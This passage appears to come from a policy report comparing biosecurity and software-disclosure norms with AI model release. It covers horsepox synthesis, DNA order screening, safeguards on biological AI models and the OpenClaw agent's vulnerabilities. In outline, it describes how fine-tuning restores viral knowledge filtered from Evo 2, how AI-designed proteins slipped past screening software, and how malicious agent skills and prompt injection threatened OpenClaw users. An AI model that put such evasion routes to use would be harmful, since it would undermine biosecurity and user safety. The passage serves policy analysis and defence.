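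The pause also applied only to new experiments. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board made any request, so other scientists already knew it could be done. The review delayed publication of the details by about half a year.

The US government responded by looking for risks earlier. A policy issued on 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began, required federal agencies to look for dual-use risks in research they were funding or considering funding. It covered certain kinds of experiment with 15 listed viruses, bacteria and toxins. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012) notes that the policy applied to federally funded research, which gave the government a penalty it could threaten but left out everyone else.

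### A privately funded virus

David Evans and Ryan Noyce, of the University of Alberta in Canada, soon showed how much the policy left out by building a horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company interested in vaccines, paid for the work, which reportedly cost about $100,000. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, a disease that vaccination had wiped out by 1980. Critics feared that publishing the method would make it easier to recreate smallpox.

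Evans told a WHO meeting about the experiment in November 2016, and Tonix issued a press release the following March. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reports that two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS ONE published it in January 2018. PLOS ONE's own dual-use research committee reviewed and approved the paper. The two rejections delayed publication but did not prevent it, because the authors needed only one journal to accept the paper.

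The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, pointed out that the US dual-use rules did not apply to privately funded research or to research abroad. The rules probably wouldn't have applied even to the same experiment in an American laboratory with a federal grant, because horsepox was not one of the listed agents. A list of dangerous organisms can miss a harmless one, even if people could learn from work on it how to make a dangerous one.

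Other reviews might have covered the work. Pandora Report's *Policy case study synthesis of horsepox virus 2018* (2024) concludes that American biosafety and ethics rules would probably have led a university to examine it. But a biosafety committee mainly asks whether an experiment could infect the staff or escape, and horsepox poses a fairly low risk of either. Canada's rules applied regardless of who funded the work, according to ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*, though they left the institution to judge the risk. Evans had discussed the project with Canadian authorities. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity expert at George Mason University, thought the rules should have caught the project.

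Evans told a reporter that "someone had to bite the bullet and do this" and that his colleagues could now go forward with their own experiments (KPBS, 2018). In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) argued that their result showed that probably no virus was beyond the reach of synthetic biology. The Brown University students who copied GPT-2 similarly argued that their success proved how little secrecy could achieve.

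The argument is reasonable as a warning to governments but weaker as a reason to publish a method, because Evans had already warned the WHO without publishing one. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, objected that publication lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and asked for stronger oversight of experiments that could lead to a pandemic.

The alarm had faded by the time Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, hardly anyone reacted. By then, one more such virus added less risk, partly because Evans had already published.

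### Codes for amateur biologists

Amateur biologists have no grants to lose and no employer to review their plans. Mackenzie Cowell and Jason Bobe founded DIYbio, a network for people who do biology as a hobby, in the Boston area in 2008. Members of the movement soon opened community laboratories, where anyone can pay a fee to use shared equipment. Genspace opened in Brooklyn in 2010 and BioCurious in California in 2011.

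In 2011 delegates from amateur groups met in London and in California and drafted two short codes of ethics, one for Europe and one for North America. Under both, members should work safely, share what they learn and use biology only for peaceful purposes. Neither code includes penalties for violations or guidance on the hardest decisions, where openness and safety conflict. This conflict made it hard to decide whether to publish the bird-flu papers, and an amateur who discovered something dangerous would face it too.

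Community laboratories had more influence than the codes. A laboratory can require training, refuse a project and exclude a member. It usually has a landlord and an insurer who want to know what it stores. Most laboratories allow only organisms that are not known to make healthy adults ill, and Genspace recruited outside biologists to advise it on safety. Grushkin, Kuiken and Millett surveyed 359 amateurs for *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (2013) and found that only 8% worked exclusively at home. The true share may be higher, because the people who answered were probably the more sociable amateurs. Still, equipment is expensive, and amateurs who share it work where others can see what they are doing.

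The FBI also tried to get to know amateur biologists. It had a poor reputation after a 2004 investigation of Steven Kurtz, a Buffalo artist who used harmless bacteria in his work, on suspicion of bioterrorism. Prosecutors eventually charged him with mail and wire fraud, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. Agents then began to visit community laboratories and attend amateurs' meetings, and in 2012 the FBI brought amateurs from several countries to a conference in California. Agents asked the amateurs to report anything suspicious and gave them someone to call.

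This was cheap, and it gave amateurs a reason to see themselves as helping to prevent attacks, but some disliked being informants. There is no public evidence of whether the contacts prevented an attack. The approach also depends on someone noticing suspicious work, such as odd cultures in a shared laboratory's fridge, and nobody sees what a hobbyist is training on a graphics card at home.

The codes also did not bind people who disagreed with them. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sells gene-editing kits to amateurs, injected himself with gene-editing material in front of an audience. The US Food and Drug Administration warned that selling gene-therapy kits for people to use on themselves was illegal, and California later required sellers to label gene-editing kits as not for self-administration. Officials could act because Zayner's company sold physical goods.

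### The safety review at iGEM

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, or iGEM, has a stronger form of self-regulation. It began as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hundreds of student teams now enter each year, and they engineer organisms to do something useful and present the results.

An iGEM team must describe its project, laboratory and precautions on safety forms. iGEM publishes a list of organisms and genetic parts that any team may use. A team that wants to use anything else must get approval from iGEM's safety reviewers before it starts that work. Teams may not release engineered organisms outside the laboratory. Teams that ignore the rules can lose their medals or their place in the competition.

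iGEM's review works because it happens while students can still change their project, and because they badly want to take part. But it depends on teams filling in their forms honestly, and iGEM has no authority over what students do afterwards. A team could also leave iGEM and continue at its own university, though it would give up its main reason for doing the project.

Small AI developers often want something from an organisation too, such as computing power. A programme that lends it, as Google's did for both student copies of GPT-2, could require the same kind of form and have staff read it before training begins. This would reach volunteer groups and students who train base models but miss most people who make adapters.

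### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Both amateur and professional biologists buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order from a sequence the customer sends. Suppliers that screen their orders check who the customer is and use software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff ask what the customer wants the DNA for before deciding whether to ship it. Some suppliers also report suspicious orders to the police.

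Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recount in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequate checks. Large suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common screening rules. The US government issued guidance in 2010, but it was voluntary. A supplier that screened orders carefully paid for the checks and risked losing impatient customers to one that didn't.

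Screening remains patchy. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify from public information, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Others may screen without saying so publicly, and the 69 probably include many of the largest suppliers.

The checks can also fail where they exist. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which researchers posed as an organisation with no laboratory and ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them. These were 12 of the 13 consortium members and 24 of the 25 non-members, so membership made almost no difference in this test. The fragments would have been enough to reconstruct the virus, but each supplier saw only its own order. Suppliers would have to compare orders with one another to notice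 a pattern, and methods for doing so are still at an early stage.

### What US law now requires

The United States has started to require screening, but only for some buyers. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal grants to use suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they did not replace it until 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement, which takes full effect in October 2027.

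Anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised.

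An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. That gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases, but it doesn't affect a privately funded company or an amateur in a community laboratory. A project with funding like Evans's could still buy from an uncertified supplier. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

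Biosecurity experts welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA, with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried about buyers who split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that laboratories can keep the older benchtop machines they already own, and that biologists can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch.

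Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers. Large American suppliers support legislation that covers the whole market because it would also bind their cheaper competitors. In June 2026 the heads of major AI companies joined life scientists and AI sceptics in asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. For the AI companies, mandatory screening is also a safeguard that suppliers would have to operate.

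The United Kingdom has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt the proposal in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms.

Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could affect roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That estimate is plausible for a law covering every buyer, but the November policy covers fewer buyers, and a foreign supplier can ignore it if none of its customers have federal grants.

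### Few biological AI models have safeguards

Biologists increasingly design proteins and DNA with AI models trained on biological data. Some work much like language models, but learn to predict the next letter of a genome instead of the next word of a sentence. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research group Epoch AI counted 1,196 AI models for biology released since about September 2024. Universities made the vast majority of them, so the field consists largely of small academic teams.

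Only 3.2% of models had any documented safeguard, and more than half of those were general-purpose language models from the largest laboratories. Among the rest, 1.4% had one. The percentages imply about 17 models with safeguards. Roughly 11 of these had some safety training after the main training, six had dangerous sequences filtered out of their training data, and one screened requests or results during use. Across the whole database, 2.5% of models had a documented pre-release risk assessment.

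Epoch AI used language models to find the relevant papers and extract the details, then checked every reported safeguard by hand. The count may still miss precautions that teams took but never wrote down. It also includes many models that had no obvious need for a safeguard because they have little potential for misuse, such as tools for designing ordinary medicines.

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, put 13 of 57 leading tools in the highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open.

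As on Hugging Face, many teams start from someone else's work. Epoch AI found that 253 of the models were fine-tuned from an existing one, 58 of them from the ESM-2 family. About 23% of the models had open weights, and 58% had public code for running them. Only 3.8% were available solely through an interface that the developer controls.

Epoch AI published its database without the information on safeguards, which would have served as a guide to unprotected models. It offers that information on request to people with a legitimate interest.

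### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The best-known attempt to make an open biological model safer involved Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released with collaborators in 2025. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on genomes from across all forms of life. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of the training data, and reported that the model predicted those viruses' sequences poorly. The startup EvolutionaryScale had taken a similar precaution with the open version of its protein model ESM3, and kept the larger versions on its own servers.

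As with the Deep Ignorance models, anyone who has the weights can continue training on the data that was left out. Two groups tested the effects of doing this.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting related viruses it had not seen. On one task relevant to misuse, it scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The fine-tuning therefore recovered some of the excluded ability, but a score of 0.6 would be of little practical use.

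Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the knowledge that filtering had excluded. They also found traces of it in the model before fine-tuning, apparently because the model had learned something about the missing viruses from the rest of its data. Filtering therefore removes less knowledge than a list of the excluded genomes would suggest.

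Neither group showed that someone could design a dangerous virus with the altered model, and predicting a sequence is much easier than making one that works. But that gap may be narrowing. Zakaria and colleagues cite an experiment in which scientists used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs were viable in the laboratory. Such viruses are harmless to people and may become useful medicines. The forum essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers lack basic measurements of what these models can do and of which precautions would matter if the models improve.

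### Proposals to control access and data

If filters are easy to undo, developers can restrict access to the weights. Zakaria and colleagues report recent calls to check the users of highly capable biological AI tools much as DNA suppliers check their customers. Under managed access, a low-risk tool could stay open to everyone, while a more dangerous one would run on the developer's servers for scientists who have proved who they are and where they work. NTI has proposed a framework for deciding how much control each tool needs.

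The bird-flu redactions failed because nobody had a system for choosing who could see the details. Managed access would avoid that problem, but it is expensive. A university group would have to run servers and vet applicants long after its grant ended and its students left. Publishing the files costs almost nothing and makes the results easier for others to check, so small teams are unlikely to choose managed access unless a funder or a shared service takes over the work. Scientists without a well-known employer, including amateurs, would also find it harder to get approval for access.

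Another proposal is to control the data used to train biological models. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) note that a model's abilities depend closely on this data. They propose five levels of control, which would keep most biological data open and apply the strictest rules to data that would add most to dangerous abilities. Epoch AI found that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power, which supports the focus on data.

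Data controls would work best for unpublished experiments. The genomes that Evo 2's developers excluded were already in public databases, so other researchers could add them back. For new data, a laboratory could decide before publication who should have access, and its funder could require it to do so. The bird-flu dispute is a close precedent, and its main lesson is that the review has to happen before the scientists have finished the work and presented it at a conference.

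### Where the comparison breaks down

Amateur biologists need equipment, somewhere to work, and fresh supplies, such as enzymes and DNA, for each new experiment. Suppliers can ask questions when they place an order, and anyone sharing their workspace may notice what they are doing. Someone with a copy of an AI model needs a computer and electricity, and can run the model repeatedly without ordering anything else.

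The difference between biology and AI is smaller while a developer is making the model. Training a large model takes data and a great deal of computing, which usually come from a provider who could set conditions, as iGEM does. But a DNA supplier can tighten its rules for every future order, while a computing provider has no control over models its customers have already released.

Neither a published scientific method nor a released model's weights can be withdrawn, but the weights take less skill and work to use. A reader of the horsepox paper still needed a laboratory, months of work and skills that are hard to learn from reading. A downloaded model already contains much of its developer's skill, and a beginner can use it the same afternoon.

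For biological models, however, physical checks still apply after the design stage. A design can't infect anyone until someone turns it into a molecule, and most people would have to order the DNA. Screening these orders can therefore reduce the harm from a model whose weights are already public, which no licence or model card can do, but only if the software recognises the design. Zakaria and colleagues describe studies in which AI-designed proteins kept their function but differed enough from known ones to escape the screening software. Major suppliers updated their software in response, though it still had difficulty detecting designs divided into fragments.

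Misusing most models that hobbyists release requires no such final step. A person who downloads an adapter trained on a classmate's face can make the pictures at once and send them to the whole school, without buying anything from a company that might refuse.

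## Disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Computer security is the other field that OpenAI cited when it held back GPT-2. Independent researchers there regularly find vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone do what a program should prevent, such as reading another person's files. Many of these researchers are students, hobbyists or consultants who have no employer and decide for themselves whether to publish. But most follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker first and publish the flaw after it is fixed or a deadline passes.

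### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1990s, a researcher who privately reported a software flaw could wait a long time for a fix. The vendor (the company or project that makes the software) had little reason to hurry while its customers didn't know about the flaw. Some researchers turned to full disclosure and immediately posted all the details, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. Customers could then protect themselves, and embarrassed vendors tended to act, but attackers could read the details too.

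The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes researchers' vulnerability reports to vendors. In October 2000 it announced on Bugtraq that, as a compromise, it would publish every vulnerability it received 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor had no fix (CERT/CC, 2000).

Neither camp got everything it wanted. Alan Paller, a security trainer, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days "plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need that long, but he conceded that CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did. Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

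### One report from discovery to publication

A researcher who reports a flaw in a photo-editing program to the vendor and gets no answer can publish after giving notice, or ask CERT/CC for help. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor. They plan to publish 45 days after first trying to reach the vendor.

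Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff tell the vendor their publication plans and will negotiate the date. They may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established technical standard. When they publish, they credit the researcher unless she asks them not to. The flaw also gets a CVE record, a numbered entry in a public catalogue that security tools and government databases use.

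Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own, gives vendors longer. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets these dates, counted from the day the team notifies the vendor:

| Vendor releases a fix | Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Day 91 to 104, with an agreed extension | Day 120 |
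| Later or never | Day 90 |

A vendor that fixes a flaw within 90 days gets 30 more days before the flaw is disclosed, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, but a vendor that meets it still gets the 30 days.

A fix can also stall before it reaches users. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, describes cases where the maker of a component has repaired it but the companies that build the component into their products have not passed the repair on. Since July 2025 the team has therefore published, within a week of each report, who received it, which product it affects, when the team sent it and when the deadline expires. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about this. In early November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several reports sent to Apple on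 30 October, with deadlines on 28 January 2027, but did not describe the flaws.

### Whether deadlines work

Google's Project Zero said around the start of 2020 that vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. It also said vendors had become much faster. The fix rate is good evidence that vendors can meet a deadline, but weaker evidence that the deadline made them faster, because the team has no matching group of flaws that it reported without a deadline. Many of these vendors are large companies with security staff, and a report from Google probably gets more attention than one from a student.

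The harm from publication is harder to measure. It depends on how many attackers already knew about the flaw, how many others could use the published details and how many users had installed the fix by then. The team has changed its rules partly to give users more time to install fixes. In 2020 it began keeping details private for the full 90 days even if a fix came early, and in 2021 it moved to the present rule.

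### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In early March 2021 Microsoft released emergency fixes for four vulnerabilities in Exchange, its email server software. Several hacking groups, including Chinese government hackers, were already exploiting the vulnerabilities. About a week later an independent researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof of concept on GitHub, which is code that demonstrates a flaw can be exploited. VICE's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* reports that the code combined two of the four vulnerabilities. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours.

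GitHub told Jang that the code violated its acceptable use policies, according to Malwarebytes (2021). Jang said the code would crash with errors as published, but it apparently needed only slight changes to work. He also argued that publishing it would prompt organisations to act, CyberScoop reports. Some analysts feared it would help a second group of attackers, ordinary criminals.

The security company Tenable sided with the researchers in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, arguing that the removal stopped defenders from studying the code while attackers carried on breaking into servers. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021) notes that copies remained available on GitLab, a competing site. Many researchers also suspected GitHub of protecting its owner, Microsoft. That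 suspicion is hard to dismiss, because Microsoft was responsible for both the flawed product and the site that removed the code.

Still, Jang had published earlier than most vendors would think fair. Under Project Zero's current rule, the details would have stayed private for about three more weeks. The hackers already inside Exchange servers gained nothing from his code, but it might have helped less skilled criminals, and many organisations had not yet installed Microsoft's fix.

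After asking the security community for comments in April, GitHub changed its rules so that it can remove proof-of-concept exploits that people are using in attacks (G5 Cyber Security, *GitHub’s new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks*). This rule is easier to apply than one that requires predicting attacks, and it leaves most security research alone. But it means GitHub acts late, when other people may already have copies. Hugging Face's moderators face the same trade-off.

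### Why researchers wait

Researchers who follow coordinated disclosure wait 45 or 90 days before they can publish a vulnerability, but they can then publish it under their own names, and a CVE record that credits them helps them find work. A developer who decides never to release a model gets nothing comparable. Leahy became known for withholding his copy of GPT-2 only because he had announced it first.

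Some companies also pay bounties for reports, but this works badly when reports become easy to write. Curl, a free program for transferring data, may have 30 billion installations, according to its lead developer's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Its maintainers ended their bounty in January 2026 because they had received too many reports that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could use.

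Legal risk can discourage researchers from disclosing a flaw. A vendor may treat unrequested testing as hacking, so some vendors offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows their rules. CERT/CC advises researchers to consider the consequences of any confidentiality agreement before they report a flaw, since signing one could prevent them from publishing later.

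Reporting a flaw doesn't help if the person who receives the report can't repair it. Volunteers maintain many widely used programs, and AI models now find flaws faster than these volunteers can check them. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began a project in which engineers check the models' findings and write repairs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. Supplying the repair with the report makes it much easier for a volunteer to act before the disclosure deadline.

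### Why a model is harder to patch

OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older term for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Howard considered the comparison the day after the announcement. He estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and $50,000 to $100,000 to train the model. That would give people time to prepare, just as a vendor has time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Publishing the model without warning would be more like a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has had time to fix it. Howard was reluctant to make that normal in AI.

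But Howard thought withholding the model would weaken defences against disinformation, because the small organisations trying to detect a campaign could not pay for their own model as a foreign government could. He also thought releasing it would bring misuse sooner, and he did not know which was worse.

People who wanted GPT-2 released also drew comparisons with computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, interviewed Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who published a copy. He pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a vulnerability, while OpenAI was waiting several months. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse, as they do in information security.

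Shevlane and Dafoe object that this reasoning depends on patches. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does little to protect users. If any of these conditions fails, publication helps defenders less.

Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from outside computing, the master-key systems used in many hotels and apartment buildings. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in these systems and said that no simple measure would fully fix it short of replacing them. Owners could learn of the problem, but many could not afford to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software.

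The norms for disclosing software vulnerabilities are designed for cases where a vendor can issue a fix, so they mostly don't suit GPT-2 or the adapters on Civitai. Detectors of GPT-2's writing were too inaccurate for practical use, and each website would have had to install and maintain one. The norms suit adapters that depict real women even less, because there is no vendor to warn and no update can stop a woman's face from being used in a deepfake. A 90-day delay before publishing such an adapter would postpone the harm without giving her any way to prevent it.

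Shevlane and Dafoe also observe that publication most helps attackers who can use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. That group is large for model weights.

They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Asking this avoids the weakness of marginal risk, which is a poor guide when many developers rely on it at once, but the question is less useful once a model is public.

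The security norm of reporting a flaw privately and setting a deadline for publication does fit hosted AI services. If someone finds a way to make a company's chatbot give dangerous advice, the company can correct it for every user before the details are published. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies already in use, so no deadline makes it safe to publish the details. Telling the developer privately is still worthwhile, because the developer can avoid the problem in the next model.

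### Flawed model files that stay in use

Some faults in AI models are ordinary software vulnerabilities. For example, certain file formats can carry code that runs when a program opens the model. Developers can fix this, at least in new copies, by using a safer format.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied what happened to 16,977 models on Hugging Face after a security scanner publicly flagged them. They searched code on GitHub and found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. On Hugging Face, 136 of the flagged models had a total of 419 fine-tuned descendants, and 1,239 public demonstration apps referred to at least one flagged model.

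One model that classifies the emotional tone of text had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. Other developers had made 24 fine-tuned versions of it and switched only four of them to the safer format. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model like this can pass on a vulnerability without knowing it exists.

A mention in code doesn't mean that anyone suffered an attack. The most-mentioned model was one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests, and a scanner can flag a file that contains nothing malicious. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined how a smaller sample of programs loaded the flagged models. In 553 of the 554 relevant places, the program lacked the matching safeguard or had turned it off. They also found no code that checked where a model had come from or whether anyone had altered it.

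Nguyen and colleagues suggest machine-readable vulnerability records for AI models, similar to CVE records. A model hub could use them to warn the developers of every fine-tuned version, package and app built on a faulty model. Programmers already get such alerts about ordinary software components. For models, the records would also have to track which model each one was derived from, and many uploaders never declare this.

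The proposal doesn't specify who should receive the report. A hobbyist may have uploaded a model under a pseudonym years ago and since lost interest. In software, CERT/CC can step in when a vendor doesn't answer. A hub could do the same for models, since it can reach users through the download page even if the author can't be reached.

### OpenClaw's release and its first reports

OpenClaw shows how rapid vulnerability disclosure can affect a release by one person. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer in Vienna, wrote it as a weekend project and published it in November 2025. It is an AI agent, a program that lets a language model act on a computer. It can run commands, read files, use a web browser and send messages through a person's usual chat apps. Steinberger released source code rather than model weights, and users connect it to a model of their choice.

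OpenClaw's developer first called the project Clawdbot, then Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and finally OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub. It became a prominent target for security researchers before it had a mature process for handling their reports, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026).

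NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an early entry for OpenClaw in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 1 February, three days after the last renaming. It links to accounts by two security firms. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories, or notices of individual flaws, between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came by 16 February, and another 150 followed in the next 12 days, while the maintainers were still fixing the first group.

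Many of the flaws arose because each part of OpenClaw had its own rules for whom to trust. Fixing one part left similar mistakes in others. This weakness is typical of a program that grows quickly from an experiment, and a deadline for each flaw does little to correct it.

In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort says that his company's AI system found 15 of the flaws within a couple of weeks and helped to fix them. AISLE sells this service, so the post is also an advertisement, but fixing the flaws was useful to a project with so few maintainers.

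### Sorting real flaws from false ones

Steinberger later wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, about 12 a day. The maintainers had published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746, or 57%, as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they closed 95. He attributed the attention to career incentives, writing that "every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". Credit encourages researchers to follow the norm, but it can also reward them for exaggerating.

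The maintainers responded by writing down what OpenClaw is supposed to do. Under their security policy, each agent serves one trusted person, and anyone else who can use the agent shares its powers. A report that the agent runs commands is therefore invalid, because running commands is its purpose. The maintainers also say they have no money for bounties and, because AI scanners produce so many findings, ask for reports from people who understand the problem (OpenClaw).

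This saved the maintainers a lot of work, but it also let them decide which risks counted as flaws. Someone who gives an agent access to a shared chat group may never have read the policy. Outside evidence suggests many reports were poor. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 358 public issues labelled as security problems in OpenClaw's repository and kept only 180 as concrete security reports. The maintainers had closed 137 of those.

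Steinberger said incoming reports had fallen significantly. Published advisories had not slowed as much. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by 15 May, 67 more than on 30 April, which is still four or five a day. Advisories are published after a vulnerability is reported and repaired, so some of these probably came from reports made during the earlier rush.

### Malicious add-ons

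OpenClaw users can add skills, packages of instructions and code that teach the agent new tasks. Anyone could publish one on ClawHub, the project's marketplace. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* that in early February the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills there, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Koi examined 2,857 skills, according to CyberMaterial, so about 12% were malicious.

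Other estimates vary widely. The security firm Bitdefender reported about 17% for the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or about 2%. The audits may have used different definitions or sampled the marketplace before and after a clean-up, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for ClawHub as a whole.

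Coordinated disclosure does little to stop malicious skills, because it would mean warning the person who wrote them, so the marketplace has to act. OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every new skill. ClawHub automatically approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. The scans repeat daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that the scanner would miss some harmful instructions written in ordinary language. Unit 42 later found a malicious skill that had passed both VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner.

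The scans also flagged harmless skills. Steinberger wrote that his team had closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month, around 460 of them from authors whose skills the system had wrongly marked as suspicious. A hobbyist who publishes a harmless skill may have to wait for an overworked volunteer to clear it.

### What changed in 2026

In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI, and OpenClaw began moving to a foundation that OpenAI supports. The project also took on Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security firm, as an adviser. Nvidia contributed engineers, and the Chinese company Tencent supplied full-time maintainers. Steinberger used to publish each new version alone, but a second person now works on releases with him, and someone must approve each one.

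By September, Trail of Bits had audited the program as part of its project with OpenAI. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and says that the maintainers had fixed every one they could act on. They released the fixes to all users in new versions.

The maintainers still have to choose how much protection users get by default. They said in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* that tighter limits brought complaints, while looser ones risked security incidents. Version 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox, a closed-off space for running untrusted code. The maintainers left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). That version is also easier to install, so it is likely to attract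 people who don't know they should turn the sandbox on.

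## Which laws reach a small developer

Most laws specific to AI models base a developer's duties on how much computing it uses in training or how much revenue it earns, and small developers usually fall far below both thresholds. But laws on sexual images, child abuse, personal data and negligence apply to individuals as well as companies. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also banned some AI tools regardless of the developer's size.

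### Where duties begin under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The act defines them loosely, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. A model normally counts if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

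The Commission calls computing an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, so the test has exceptions. A model above the threshold does not count if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold may count. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation. Academic groups and non-profits had built several of the smaller models in its draft only for research, and the Commission decided that these were not typical of what the act should cover.

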